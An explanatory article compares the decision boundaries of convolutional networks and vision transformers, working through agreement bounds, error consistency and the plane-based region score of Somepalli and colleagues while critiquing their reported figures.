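# Comparing the decision boundaries of convolutional networks and vision transformers

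## Why two classifiers can agree on test images and differ elsewhere

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are neural networks that sort images into categories. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A ViT cuts the image into patches and passes information between every pair of patches. People usually compare the two by accuracy, the share of held-out test images that each labels correctly. They can also compare how the networks divide up the set of all possible images, most of which no camera will ever take. Two equally accurate networks may differ a good deal in how they divide up this larger set.

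Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* that ResNet-18 (a standard CNN) and a small ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries between classes. They took this as a sign that CNNs and ViTs reach low test error by different inductive strategies. Both the observation and this interpretation can be tested.

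### Class regions and the space between images

A colour image in the common benchmark CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels and three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier must assign a label to every point in that space, including images of television static. All the inputs with the same label form a class region, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

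The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and there are roughly 10^7398 possible images of that size. A small sample can still represent a large population, as a poll of a thousand people can for a country of millions, but the test images all come from the same tiny part of the space. Pixels chosen at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture, as *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) points out. Neighbouring pixels are also far from independent. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) plots one such pair for 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and the values cluster along the diagonal, where the two are equal. The same paper cites an estimate that the photographs in ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, vary along only 25 to 40 dimensions.

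According to *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), common image datasets occupy disconnected regions of input space, and an image's class label is a good guide to which region it belongs to. A boundary between two classes can therefore run through a gap that contains no images.

### The diagonal example

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a value between −1 and 1, so the input space is a square. Suppose also that the two pixels are always equal in real data, so all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The correct label is "positive" on the upper half of the diagonal and "negative" on the lower half.

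Model A labels points by the sign of x₁ and model B by the sign of x₂. The data lie on the diagonal, where the two signs are the same, so the models agree on every data point and both classify them all correctly. Over the whole square, they agree only where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, which is two of the four quadrants, or 50% of the area. A's boundary is the vertical line through the centre and B's is the horizontal one. They cross at the centre, which is the only point where the data change class.

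A larger test set from the same source would not reveal the difference between A and B. The result is similar if the data lie only near the diagonal. If x₂ differs from x₁ by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, A and B disagree on about 2.5% of the data, all of it near the centre, but they still disagree on half the square. Someone who measured 97.5% agreement on such a test set would reasonably but wrongly conclude that A and B were almost the same function.

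### Agreement on the data and agreement over the space

*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with two definitions of agreement. The agreement of two models under a probability distribution Q over input space is the probability that they give the same label to a point drawn from Q. If Q is the distribution that the data come from, this is distributional agreement, which can be estimated by test agreement, the share of test images to which both models give the same label, right or wrong. If Q is uniform, it is geometric agreement, the fraction of the input space's volume on which the models give the same label. For A and B, distributional agreement is 1 and geometric agreement is 0.5.

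One of their illustrations uses a support vector machine (SVM) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset. Both have an accuracy of 94%, yet they agree on only 45% of the space. Two models with equal accuracy can err on different test points, but if each is wrong on 6% of them, they can disagree on at most 12%. The SVM and MLP therefore agree on at least 88% of the test points, far more than their 45% agreement across the space.

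Two classifiers can also agree over most of the input space and differ on the test set. Santos and colleagues compared a logistic regression and a decision tree that agreed on 95% of the space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, because many of the test points fell in the thin bands where the two disagreed. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that high agreement over the whole space must carry over to any sample from it, but this example shows that only perfect agreement guarantees that.

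The main experiment compares pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 datasets from the public UCI repository. The two kinds of agreement were fairly closely correlated (0.745), but on several datasets distributional agreement was above 0.8 and geometric agreement was below 0.3. All of this evidence comes from small tabular and synthetic data, so it establishes that the gap occurs with ordinary learning methods but not how large it is for image networks.

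The uniform distribution is also a poor basis for comparing image classifiers, because uniform samples of pixel space look like static. Somepalli and colleagues found that a trained network tends to give nearly all static the same one or two labels. Their DenseNet, another CNN, labelled it "bird", and their ViT labelled it "frog" or "automobile". Geometric agreement between these two networks would be close to zero, but it would be close to one for two networks that happened to share a default label. Neither value would have much to do with how the networks label pictures. Region agreement, the share of points that both networks label the same in a chosen part of input space, such as a plane through three images, is more useful, though it depends on the region chosen.

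### What decides between functions that fit equally well

If A and B fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which function training produces. Whatever makes a learning method prefer one such function over others is usually called its inductive bias. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, describe inductive bias as the assumptions about a task that are built into the architecture and the training algorithm.

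Suppose all the training data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and a linear model labels each point by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. At a data point (t, t) this score equals (w₁ + w₂)t, so the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Their difference, w₁ − w₂, keeps its random initial value, and it helps determine the label everywhere off the diagonal.

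*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for small neural networks. If the data lie in a linear subspace and training uses no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace do not change during training. Real images do not lie in an exact linear subspace and most training recipes do use regularisation, so the result is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for describing a ResNet.

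Architecture can determine which boundary a network learns even when it doesn't limit what the network can represent. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared fully connected and convolutional networks without nonlinearities. Both kinds can compute any weighted sum of their inputs, and nothing else. When a flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent still leads them to different boundaries. The fully connected network, whatever its depth, converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. The convolutional network is biased towards weights made up of few spatial frequencies, and this bias grows stronger with depth. The filters in this analysis span the whole input, so the effect comes from reusing weights across positions, not from small filters.

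In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) were each enough to classify the images correctly, so testing on images from the same source could not show which one the network used. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut.

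### How a ResNet and a ViT process an image

The reason is how a CNN processes an image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a CNN whose basic part is a filter of 3 by 3 pixels. The filter computes a weighted sum over a pixel and its eight neighbours, using the same weights at every position, which produces a map of where a small pattern occurs in the image. The next layer applies new filters to these maps, so each of its values depends on a 5 by 5 window of the image, and the window grows with depth.

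The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 starts with a layer of 7 by 7 filters, followed by sixteen layers of 3 by 3 filters in four stages. Each stage after the first halves the resolution, from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7, and doubles the number of filters, from 64 to 512. Shortcut connections add the input of each two-layer block to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction to its input. This makes deep networks easier to train. After the last stage, the network averages each feature map over all positions, which discards most of the information about where a pattern was, and a final layer turns the averages into class scores.

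Unlike a convolutional network, the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) starts by dividing an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. The same linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark the patch's place, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

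The network then alternates between two kinds of layer. A self-attention layer computes weights for each patch based on how well its vector matches those of all the patches, then updates the patch with a weighted average of information from all of them. Each self-attention layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas in a ResNet they can interact only once the windows have grown large enough. The other kind of layer is a small MLP that processes each vector separately. The class scores come from the final state of the class token. Somepalli and colleagues used a small ViT with six layers, eight heads and patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which makes 64 patches for a CIFAR-10 image.

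A CNN has built-in locality, shared filters and a hierarchy from small windows to large ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT's position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the network must learn from the data which patches are neighbours. The position embeddings also make it easy for a ViT to learn a rule like "stars are in the top right".

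The difference is one of degree, though, because a ViT keeps some of a convolutional network's built-in structure. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, observe that a ViT drops the hierarchy but still applies the same weights to every patch, and that it keeps some locality because the pixels within a patch always enter together. They removed this remaining locality by treating every pixel as its own patch. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) rose from 83.7% with 2 by 2 patches to 86.4% for a ViT of the same size, so high accuracy evidently does not require locality.

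A ViT can also learn to attend locally during training. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found both local and global heads in the lowest layers of ViTs trained on about 300 million images, while large ViTs trained on ImageNet alone did not learn to attend locally in those layers. Augmentation can also make heads more local. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The most local head's average attention distance was at most 0.024 of the image diagonal in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. How much a ViT's inductive bias differs from a CNN's therefore depends partly on the training recipe.

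### Freedom away from the data

How much this matters depends on how well the data cover the input space. Mori and Weber study a case where they cover it fully. A small convolutional network labels Gaussian noise that spreads in every direction, and two other networks learn from these examples. One is convolutional, and the other has the same small windows but separate weights at each of its P positions. When the positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same learning curve, except that the one without shared weights takes P times as long. Inductive bias here affects how many samples the networks need, but not what they eventually learn. By contrast, no number of samples from the diagonal can distinguish A from B.

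Photographs have strongly correlated pixels and leave empty regions of input space between the classes. Training determines the labels a network gives to the training images and, because small changes to an input usually change the output only a little, to images close to them. Farther away, the label depends on how the network generalizes. A ResNet generalizes through small filters whose responses it averages over the image, and a ViT through weighted mixtures of patches, so the two can place their boundaries differently.

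Two classifiers that agree on test images may also agree elsewhere. In the diagonal example, training with a standard classification loss keeps increasing the sum w₁ + w₂, while the difference between the weights stays fixed. The sum eventually becomes much larger than the difference, so every long run ends near the same function, the sign of x₁ + x₂, whatever its starting weights. Different architectures could converge in the same way, but whether a ResNet and a ViT do so has to be measured.

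## Checking how far the test predictions agree

The different boundaries that Somepalli and colleagues reported are surprising only if their ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data, so test agreement is the first thing to check. If two networks give different labels to many test images, their boundaries must differ around those images, and the difference may simply mean that one network has learned the task less well.

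### What accuracy alone implies

Suppose one model has accuracy a and another has accuracy b. Even if their errors never fall on the same image, both are right on a + b − 1 of the test set, and two models that are both right give the same label. That is the least they can agree. When exactly one of them is right, their labels differ, and this must happen on at least |a − b| of the images. So

a + b − 1 ≤ test agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

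The lower bound is calculated the same way as the 88% minimum agreement for the SVM and the MLP. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to warn against drawing strong conclusions from high agreement between accurate models.

The 2022 pair has the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 95.30% and the ViT 75.49% when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each averaged over three runs. Their agreement must therefore lie between 70.8% and 80.2%, so they labelled at least 1,981 of the 10,000 test images differently. The maximum possible agreement is lower with the paper's other two optimisers, at 77.9% and 79.0%.

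Agreement of 80% is similar compared with the 10% expected from two models guessing at random among ten classes, but the seed baseline is a better standard. This is the agreement between two training runs of one architecture that differ only in their random seed. Two ResNet-18 runs with 95.3% accuracy must agree on at least 90.6% of the images, more than ten points above the highest possible agreement between the ResNet and the ViT. By that standard, the two networks' predictions are not similar, so the experiment does not match its own description. The boundaries may differ as much as Somepalli and colleagues thought, but these two networks can't show that such a difference coexists with near-identical test predictions.

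Nguyen and colleagues trained ViTs that did better on the harder CIFAR-100, so the low score isn't a limit of the ViT architecture either.

### Error consistency

Agreement rises with accuracy, so a fair measure must subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed such a measure, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It depends only on whether each model classified each image correctly, not on which labels the models predicted.

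Let c_obs be the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would be

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Error consistency is the statistic known as Cohen's kappa, applied to these right-or-wrong outcomes:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Error consistency is 1 when the models succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 when their successes and failures overlap as much as chance would predict, and negative when they overlap less than that.

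Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy and are both right or both wrong on 86% of the images. By chance, this would happen on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the images. The observed excess is 0.86 − 0.68 = 0.18, out of a possible 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, so κ is about 0.56, a little over half of the way from chance to perfect overlap.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) consider a model that copies another model's outcome with some probability and otherwise answers independently. They prove that κ equals this probability when the two models are equally accurate. The two models in the example behave as if one copied the other's outcome on 56% of the images.

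κ is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high κ can be. For the 2022 pair, c_exp is 0.731 and c_obs can be at most 0.802, so κ can't exceed 0.26, even if the ViT misclassifies every image that the ResNet does. Very high accuracy also makes κ hard to interpret. Klein and colleagues show that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the models is perfect, however accurate the other is. They recommend test sets on which the models score around 75%, and no more than 90%.

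Error consistency also ignores which wrong label each model chooses, which test agreement takes into account. If one model calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a frog, κ counts the image as a match because both are wrong, even though their labels differ. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compares several ViTs and a ResNet with human observers on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ViTs were closer to the humans by κ, but the ResNet was closer in which wrong categories it chose.

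The study compared each network only with people, so it gives no figure for agreement between the ViTs and the ResNet. Their κ values with the same people differ, which implies that they classify partly different sets of images correctly, because two networks that got the same images right would have the same κ.

### Measured agreement between CNNs and ViTs

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) makes the direct comparison on ImageNet. It pairs a ResNet-50, the base model, with dozens of other networks, all with accuracies between 74% and 78%. This removes most of the mismatch that undermines the comparison of the 2022 pair. For each pair, the paper counts the images that only one of the two models classified correctly. The table shows some of the results. The κ values are calculated from the other columns and the base model's accuracy of 76.5%.

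| Model paired with the ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Only one of the two is right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 run | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 75.6% | 10.8% | 0.70 |
| Inception-V3 (CNN) | 77.4% | 12.7% | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 77.9% | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| DeiT-Tiny (ViT), trained by distillation | 74.5% | 12.5% | 0.66 |

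The ViT-B/16 disagrees with the ResNet-50 more than any of the 16 CNNs of other designs, whose disagreement rates range from 10.3% to 12.7%. With 50,000 validation images, sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. The other two ViTs fall inside the CNN range. One was trained on more data, and the other learned partly by imitating another network's outputs (distillation), so the three ViTs differ in training as well as size. Each row also represents only one trained network. It seems that a ViT can disagree with a ResNet more than other CNNs do, but doesn't have to.

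Changing only the training can have an effect this large. Another ResNet-50, trained with heavy label smoothing to give less confident answers, differed from the base model on 11.3% of images, more than the DenseNet did. Networks trained on images paired with text from the web differed most, on 17% to 23% of images.

These percentages measure correctness, so they give only a range for test agreement. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 were both right on about 68% of images and both wrong on about 17%. They therefore gave the same label to between about 68% and 85% of the test set, depending on how often they made the same mistake. For the two ResNet-50 runs, the range is 72% to 91%. So this CNN and this ViT disagree on at least one image in seven, even though their accuracy is nearly equal.

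Some of that disagreement is useful. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the predictions of the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16, accuracy rose to 78.9%, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50 runs, even though the ViT was the less accurate of the two networks. Each network evidently classifies some images correctly and confidently that the other gets wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues compared networks on harder material. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, with 16 broad categories as the possible answers. For five of these sets they report the error consistency of a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks:

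| Image set | VGG-16 (CNN) | ViT-S | BagNet-9 (CNN) | ResNet-50 trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Stylised images | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Shape-texture conflicts | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The ViT is less consistent with the ResNet-50 than VGG-16 is on all five sets, with an average κ of 0.53 against 0.66, which fits the ImageNet result. But the ViT is more consistent with the ResNet-50 than two other CNNs are. One is BagNet-9, which uses only very small patches of the image. The other is a second ResNet-50, trained on images whose textures were replaced by the styles of paintings, though on silhouettes the difference is only 0.01. This pattern would be surprising if CNNs and ViTs classified images in fundamentally different ways.

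Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks agree because they learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but that a person wouldn't use. In their account, a flexible network will learn these shortcuts whatever its architecture. Changing the training data removes some of them, and a very constrained network like BagNet-9 can't use them all. The table fits this explanation, but Geirhos and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and a couple of the gaps are small.

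Small differences in κ may be noise, because the edge and silhouette sets contain only 160 images each. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers and found that the 95% confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. The silhouette values of 0.71 for VGG-16 and 0.68 for the ViT are therefore too close to show a real difference. The ViTs in this study were also more accurate on altered images than standard CNNs were, and a difference in accuracy can lower κ by itself.

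Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals around the 2021 scores for how closely each of the 52 models matched humans, and every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. The broad gap between humans and machines remained, but much of the ranking of models did not hold up. They recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier. Their 2025 paper re-analyses the older networks, so all the CNN–ViT figures above describe models from 2021 or earlier. Newer models have different training recipes and higher accuracies, and their figures could be higher or lower than these.

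### How very easy and very hard images inflate agreement

Error consistency corrects for accuracy but treats all images as equally difficult, which they aren't in real test sets. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 deliberately different ImageNet models, including a ViT, a recurrent network and a network trained without labels. Nearly all of the models got the same 46.0% of the images right and another 11.5% wrong, which left only 42.5% useful for distinguishing the models.

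This strongly affects κ. Suppose two models with 70% accuracy are both right on the 46.0% and both wrong on the 11.5%, and their errors on the remaining images are independent. To reach 70% overall, each must be right on about 56% of the remaining images, and they will match on about 51% of those by chance. They therefore match on 79% of the test set. If their errors were independent on the whole test set, they would match on 58%, so κ is 0.50. That value would suggest moderate consistency, even though the models' errors on the remaining images are unrelated.

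A κ of 0.60 between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 is weaker evidence of a shared strategy than it appears, because much of the agreement could come from images that any competent classifier gets right and some that hardly any classifier gets right.

Meding and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they trained variants of ResNet-18 that each changed one thing, such as the random seed, the order of the data or the optimiser. In one variant they replaced the architecture with a DenseNet. Every variant had a κ of about 0.7 with the original network, and changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the graphics hardware. When they removed the very easy and very hard images from the test set, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that the easy and hard images had been hiding real differences between the models.

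That conclusion is probably right, but the drop exaggerates the effect. The procedure uses the models' own answers to choose which images to remove, so it mostly removes agreements. With only two models, it would remove all of them, and κ would be negative by construction. Meding and colleagues reply that any given pair can still agree on the remaining images. This is true, and a larger group of models reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the images with one group of models and comparing a different group would avoid the bias.

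A test with people gives independent evidence that the difficulty lies in the images. People who were shown one image that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong picked out the easier one 81% of the time. The hard images more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. Wrong labels in the dataset explained only a small part of the effect.

### Keeping the images that both models label alike

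Easy images are useful for comparing decision boundaries because both models usually classify them the same way, though this makes them poor for telling the models apart by their predictions. If both models classify an image as a cat, we can compare how far each model's cat region extends around it and which class lies beyond. If one model predicts "cat" and the other "dog", any difference found near the image will mix that disagreement with differences in the shape of the regions.

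The effect is large for the 2022 pair. With test agreement of at most 80.2%, the chance that the two networks agree on all three of a random set of three test images is at most about 52%. Roughly half of planes through three test images would therefore include at least one image that the networks label differently. Somepalli and colleagues drew their planes through training images, where agreement is probably higher, but the same check applies.

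Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, apply this restriction by measuring similarity only on images that both models classify correctly. They argue that when models make nearly the same predictions, comparing those predictions is uninformative, and one has to look at how they change around each image. Their rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since two models that make the same mistake also share a starting label.

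Keeping only the images that both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 classify correctly discards about 32% of the test set. The discarded images are mostly the difficult ones, which are also the most likely to lie near a boundary. *Beyond accuracy* makes the related point that, for accurate classifiers, the few errors reveal more about strategy than the many images on which they agree. A careful comparison would measure the boundaries around the images both models get right and report separately on those where the models disagree, including how many there are and how many disagreements two runs of the same architecture would produce.

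Two networks can give an image the same label even when one is nearly certain and the other is almost undecided. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 copies of a small CNN to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and compared each copy with the average of the others. One of their measures was churn, the share of test images that two models label differently. Two copies could have similar accuracy and similar churn while one produced more outputs close to the point where the label flips, and their predicted labels on the test set would not reveal this difference.

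## Plotting class regions and scoring their overlap

Class regions in 3,072 dimensions can't be drawn directly, so Somepalli and colleagues plotted a flat slice through them. They picked three CIFAR-10 images, computed the plane that passes through all three, and had each network label a grid of points on it. Every point on the plane is a small image, often a see-through mixture of the three, so a network can label it like any other input. Colouring the points by label produces a map of the class regions. The overlap score for two networks is the share of points that have the same colour on both maps.

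### Building a plane through three images

Call the images x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a list of 3,072 pixel values. The differences v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁ point from the first image to the other two. They are rarely at right angles, so using them directly as the axes of a plot would distort its shapes. The remedy is to remove from v₂ the part that runs along v₁:

c = (v₁ · v₂) / (v₁ · v₁)

u = v₂ − c v₁

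The dot means multiplying two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The new direction u is at right angles to v₁, and every point on the plane has the form

x₁ + αv₁ + βu.

On the map, x₁ is at (0, 0), x₂ at (1, 0) and x₃ at (c, 1). If the three images are equally far apart, c is 0.5.

The formula that Somepalli and colleagues print can't be right. It leaves out x₁, and it multiplies v₁ by the larger of v₁ · v₁ and |v₁ · v₂|. Because v₁ · v₁ is a squared distance, typically in the hundreds for two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, even a small α would give a point far outside the range of real images. They probably meant to divide the factor by v₁ · v₁, which makes it the larger of 1 and |c|, a sensible way to stretch the map when x₃ lies beyond x₂.

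Both α and β run from −0.1 to 1.1, so the map has an area of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 in these coordinates. Somepalli and colleagues describe the method as focusing on the convex hull of the images, which is the triangle of mixtures whose three weights are non-negative and add up to one. That triangle has an area of at most 0.5, so at least 65% of the map lies outside it. With c = 0.5, for example, the point α = 0, β = 1 is x₃ + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and some of its pixels may be darker than black or brighter than white. If the score samples the same rectangle as the plots, most of its points also lie outside the triangle.

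A map also shows only one slice of the input space. Two "bird" regions that look separate on the map may connect outside the plane, and a class missing from the map may begin very close to the plane.

### Why planes through noise show almost nothing

A trained network gives nearly all images of static the same one or two labels, so planes through these images produce nearly blank maps. Somepalli and colleagues got similar maps from CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels. They attribute this to concentration of measure, a mathematical fact about high-dimensional spaces.

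Mean brightness is a simple example. If every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a single value has a standard deviation of about 0.29, but the average of 3,072 of them has one of only about 0.005. Nearly all static images therefore have almost the same brightness. Any other function that changes slowly enough as the pixels change will also have almost the same value for nearly all static images.

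To state this precisely, let f be one output of a network, such as its confidence in "bird". It takes n pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that for any two images x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the images. The constant L limits how steep f can be, and for mean brightness it is 1. Let m be the median of f over all possible images. Then, for an image of uniform random pixels, f(x) is within t of m with probability at least

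1 − L e^(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The printed lemma has 2π in the exponent, but the last line of Somepalli and colleagues' proof has π, which follows from the underlying inequality.

The proof starts from the set of images where f is at most m, which fills at least half of the cube of all possible images. In a high-dimensional cube, extending such a set by a modest distance in every direction makes it fill nearly the whole cube. Since f rises slowly, it can't exceed m + t anywhere in the extended set. The same argument, applied to the set where f is at least m, shows that f is rarely below m − t. If every class score stays near its median, and one median is clearly the highest, nearly all static gets the same label.

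For CIFAR-10 and t = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 99.4% when L is 5, 78% when L is 10 and only 10% when L is 20. Real networks are much steeper than this in places. If a network's confidence falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.5, L is at least 111 and the lemma gives no guarantee. Adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly by optimisation so that a network mislabels them, show that ordinary networks change about this abruptly near photographs. So the lemma makes the blank maps unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that a ResNet or a ViT must produce them, and the evidence that they do is the maps themselves.

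Either way, planes through photographs are more informative, because they pass through the part of the space where training has shaped the boundaries.

### The region score

To compare two networks over many planes, Somepalli and colleagues count the grid points to which both give the same label:

R = average over planes of (points with the same label / all points).

The paper used 500 triplets of training images and a 50 by 50 grid of 2,500 points on each triplet's plane, giving 1.25 million labelled points for each network. Its reproducibility score, R, is the agreement between the two networks' class regions on these planes.

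It also describes the score as "intersection over union", which is a different quantity. Each map can be treated as a set of 2,500 pairs, each made of a point and its label. If two networks agree on 2,000 points, the two sets share 2,000 pairs and contain 3,000 different pairs between them, so the intersection over union is 0.67. The formula divides the 2,000 agreements by the 2,500 points instead, which gives 0.80. In general, an agreement score of *a* corresponds to an intersection over union of *a*/(2 − *a*).

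It is not entirely clear whether Somepalli and colleagues computed the plain fraction of points on which two runs agree or an intersection over union, because their scoring script is named calculate_iou.py. Their published figures fit the plain fraction better. Two runs of one of their weaker networks score 82.55% on ordinary test images, and each run is wrong on about 18% of those images. If that score were an intersection over union, the runs would agree on 90% of the test set, which would require them to make nearly all the same mistakes. The percentages below are therefore treated as shares of points.

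### What the maps and scores showed

Somepalli and colleagues compared seven architectures. Four are CNNs: VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, a ResNet with many more filters per layer. The others are the small ViT, a plain fully connected network with five hidden layers, and an MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. They trained each architecture three times with different seeds and plotted the class regions on the plane through three images, one each of an airplane, a frog and a bird.

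The CNN maps all look alike. The fully connected network's maps break up into many more pieces. The ViT and MLP-Mixer maps consistently show an "automobile" region that the CNN maps lack, even though none of the three images is an automobile. Different runs of the same architecture produce similar maps, and WideResNet's are the most similar.

The automobile region is the most concrete difference in the paper, but it is hard to attribute to self-attention because the MLP-Mixer has none. The Mixer does share other traits with the ViT, namely patches of 4 by 4 pixels, no small sliding filters, and lower accuracy than the CNNs. Another possible explanation is that the extra region appears where the blends are so unfamiliar that the ViT gives them a default label, since it also labelled static in the noise planes "frog" or "automobile". An easy test would be to compare the label each run gives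 to static with the label of its extra region.

A single plane might not be representative, so Somepalli and colleagues also calculated the region score for each pair of architectures, using five training runs and 500 planes. The CNNs scored as highly similar to one another. This included VGG, which has no shortcut connections, so those connections seem to have little effect on the regions. The ViT, the MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed substantially from the CNNs and from each other.

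These scores support the claim that architecture and class regions are related. Somepalli (2024) repeats in the abstract of her dissertation, *Understanding Failure Modes of Deep Learning Models*, that changes of architecture significantly alter decision boundaries. But the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of accuracy. VGG reached 93.13% accuracy and ResNet-18 95.30%, against 82.04% for the MLP-Mixer and 75.49% for the ViT. The same pattern of scores could arise if networks that learned the task well had similar maps whatever their design, while networks that learned it badly each made different errors.

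A weakened CNN would help decide between the two explanations. Someone could train a ResNet-18 on fewer images until it reached only 75% accuracy, then compare its maps with those of a full-strength ResNet-18 and of the ViT. If the weak ResNet's maps still resembled the strong ResNet's much more than the ViT's, accuracy would be an unlikely explanation.

### How much disagreement comes from the random seed

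Two runs of one architecture don't have identical maps, so some of the disagreement between a ResNet and a ViT has nothing to do with their architectures. Somepalli and colleagues report how often runs with different seeds agree, on ordinary test images, on randomly altered test images and on the planes:

| Inputs compared | WideResNet (widest version) | ResNet-18 | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
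| Test images | 96.24% | 95.96% | 86.94% | 82.55% |
| Altered test images | 84.79% | 84.02% | 78.44% | 69.89% |
| Points on planes | 86.61% | 83.74% | 75.13% | 66.51% |

Two ResNet-18 runs disagree on about 4% of test images and 16% of plane points, so even within one architecture, much of the space between images has no consistent class. A ResNet and a ViT would have to disagree on more than 16% of plane points to differ more than two ResNets do.

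The ViT column is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The main text gives the same plane score, 75.13%, for the ViT trained with SGD, so the two appear to be the same model. That ViT has an accuracy of 75.49%, so two runs would each be wrong on about a quarter of the test set, yet they reportedly agree on 87% of it. They could do so only if they shared most of their mistakes. If their error consistency were 0.7, both runs would be wrong on about 19% of the images and would have to choose the same wrong label for 90% of those. An error consistency of 0.7 is typical for variants of a ResNet-18 in the 2021 study by Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues. The same calculation gives 60% for the ResNet-18 and 36% for the MLP-Mixer, instead of 90%.

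The test agreement in the table may come from a more accurate ViT than the one in the accuracy figures, but the supplement has no information about this. A more accurate ViT could agree with the ResNet-18 on more than 80.2% of test images, the maximum possible for a ViT with 75.49% accuracy.

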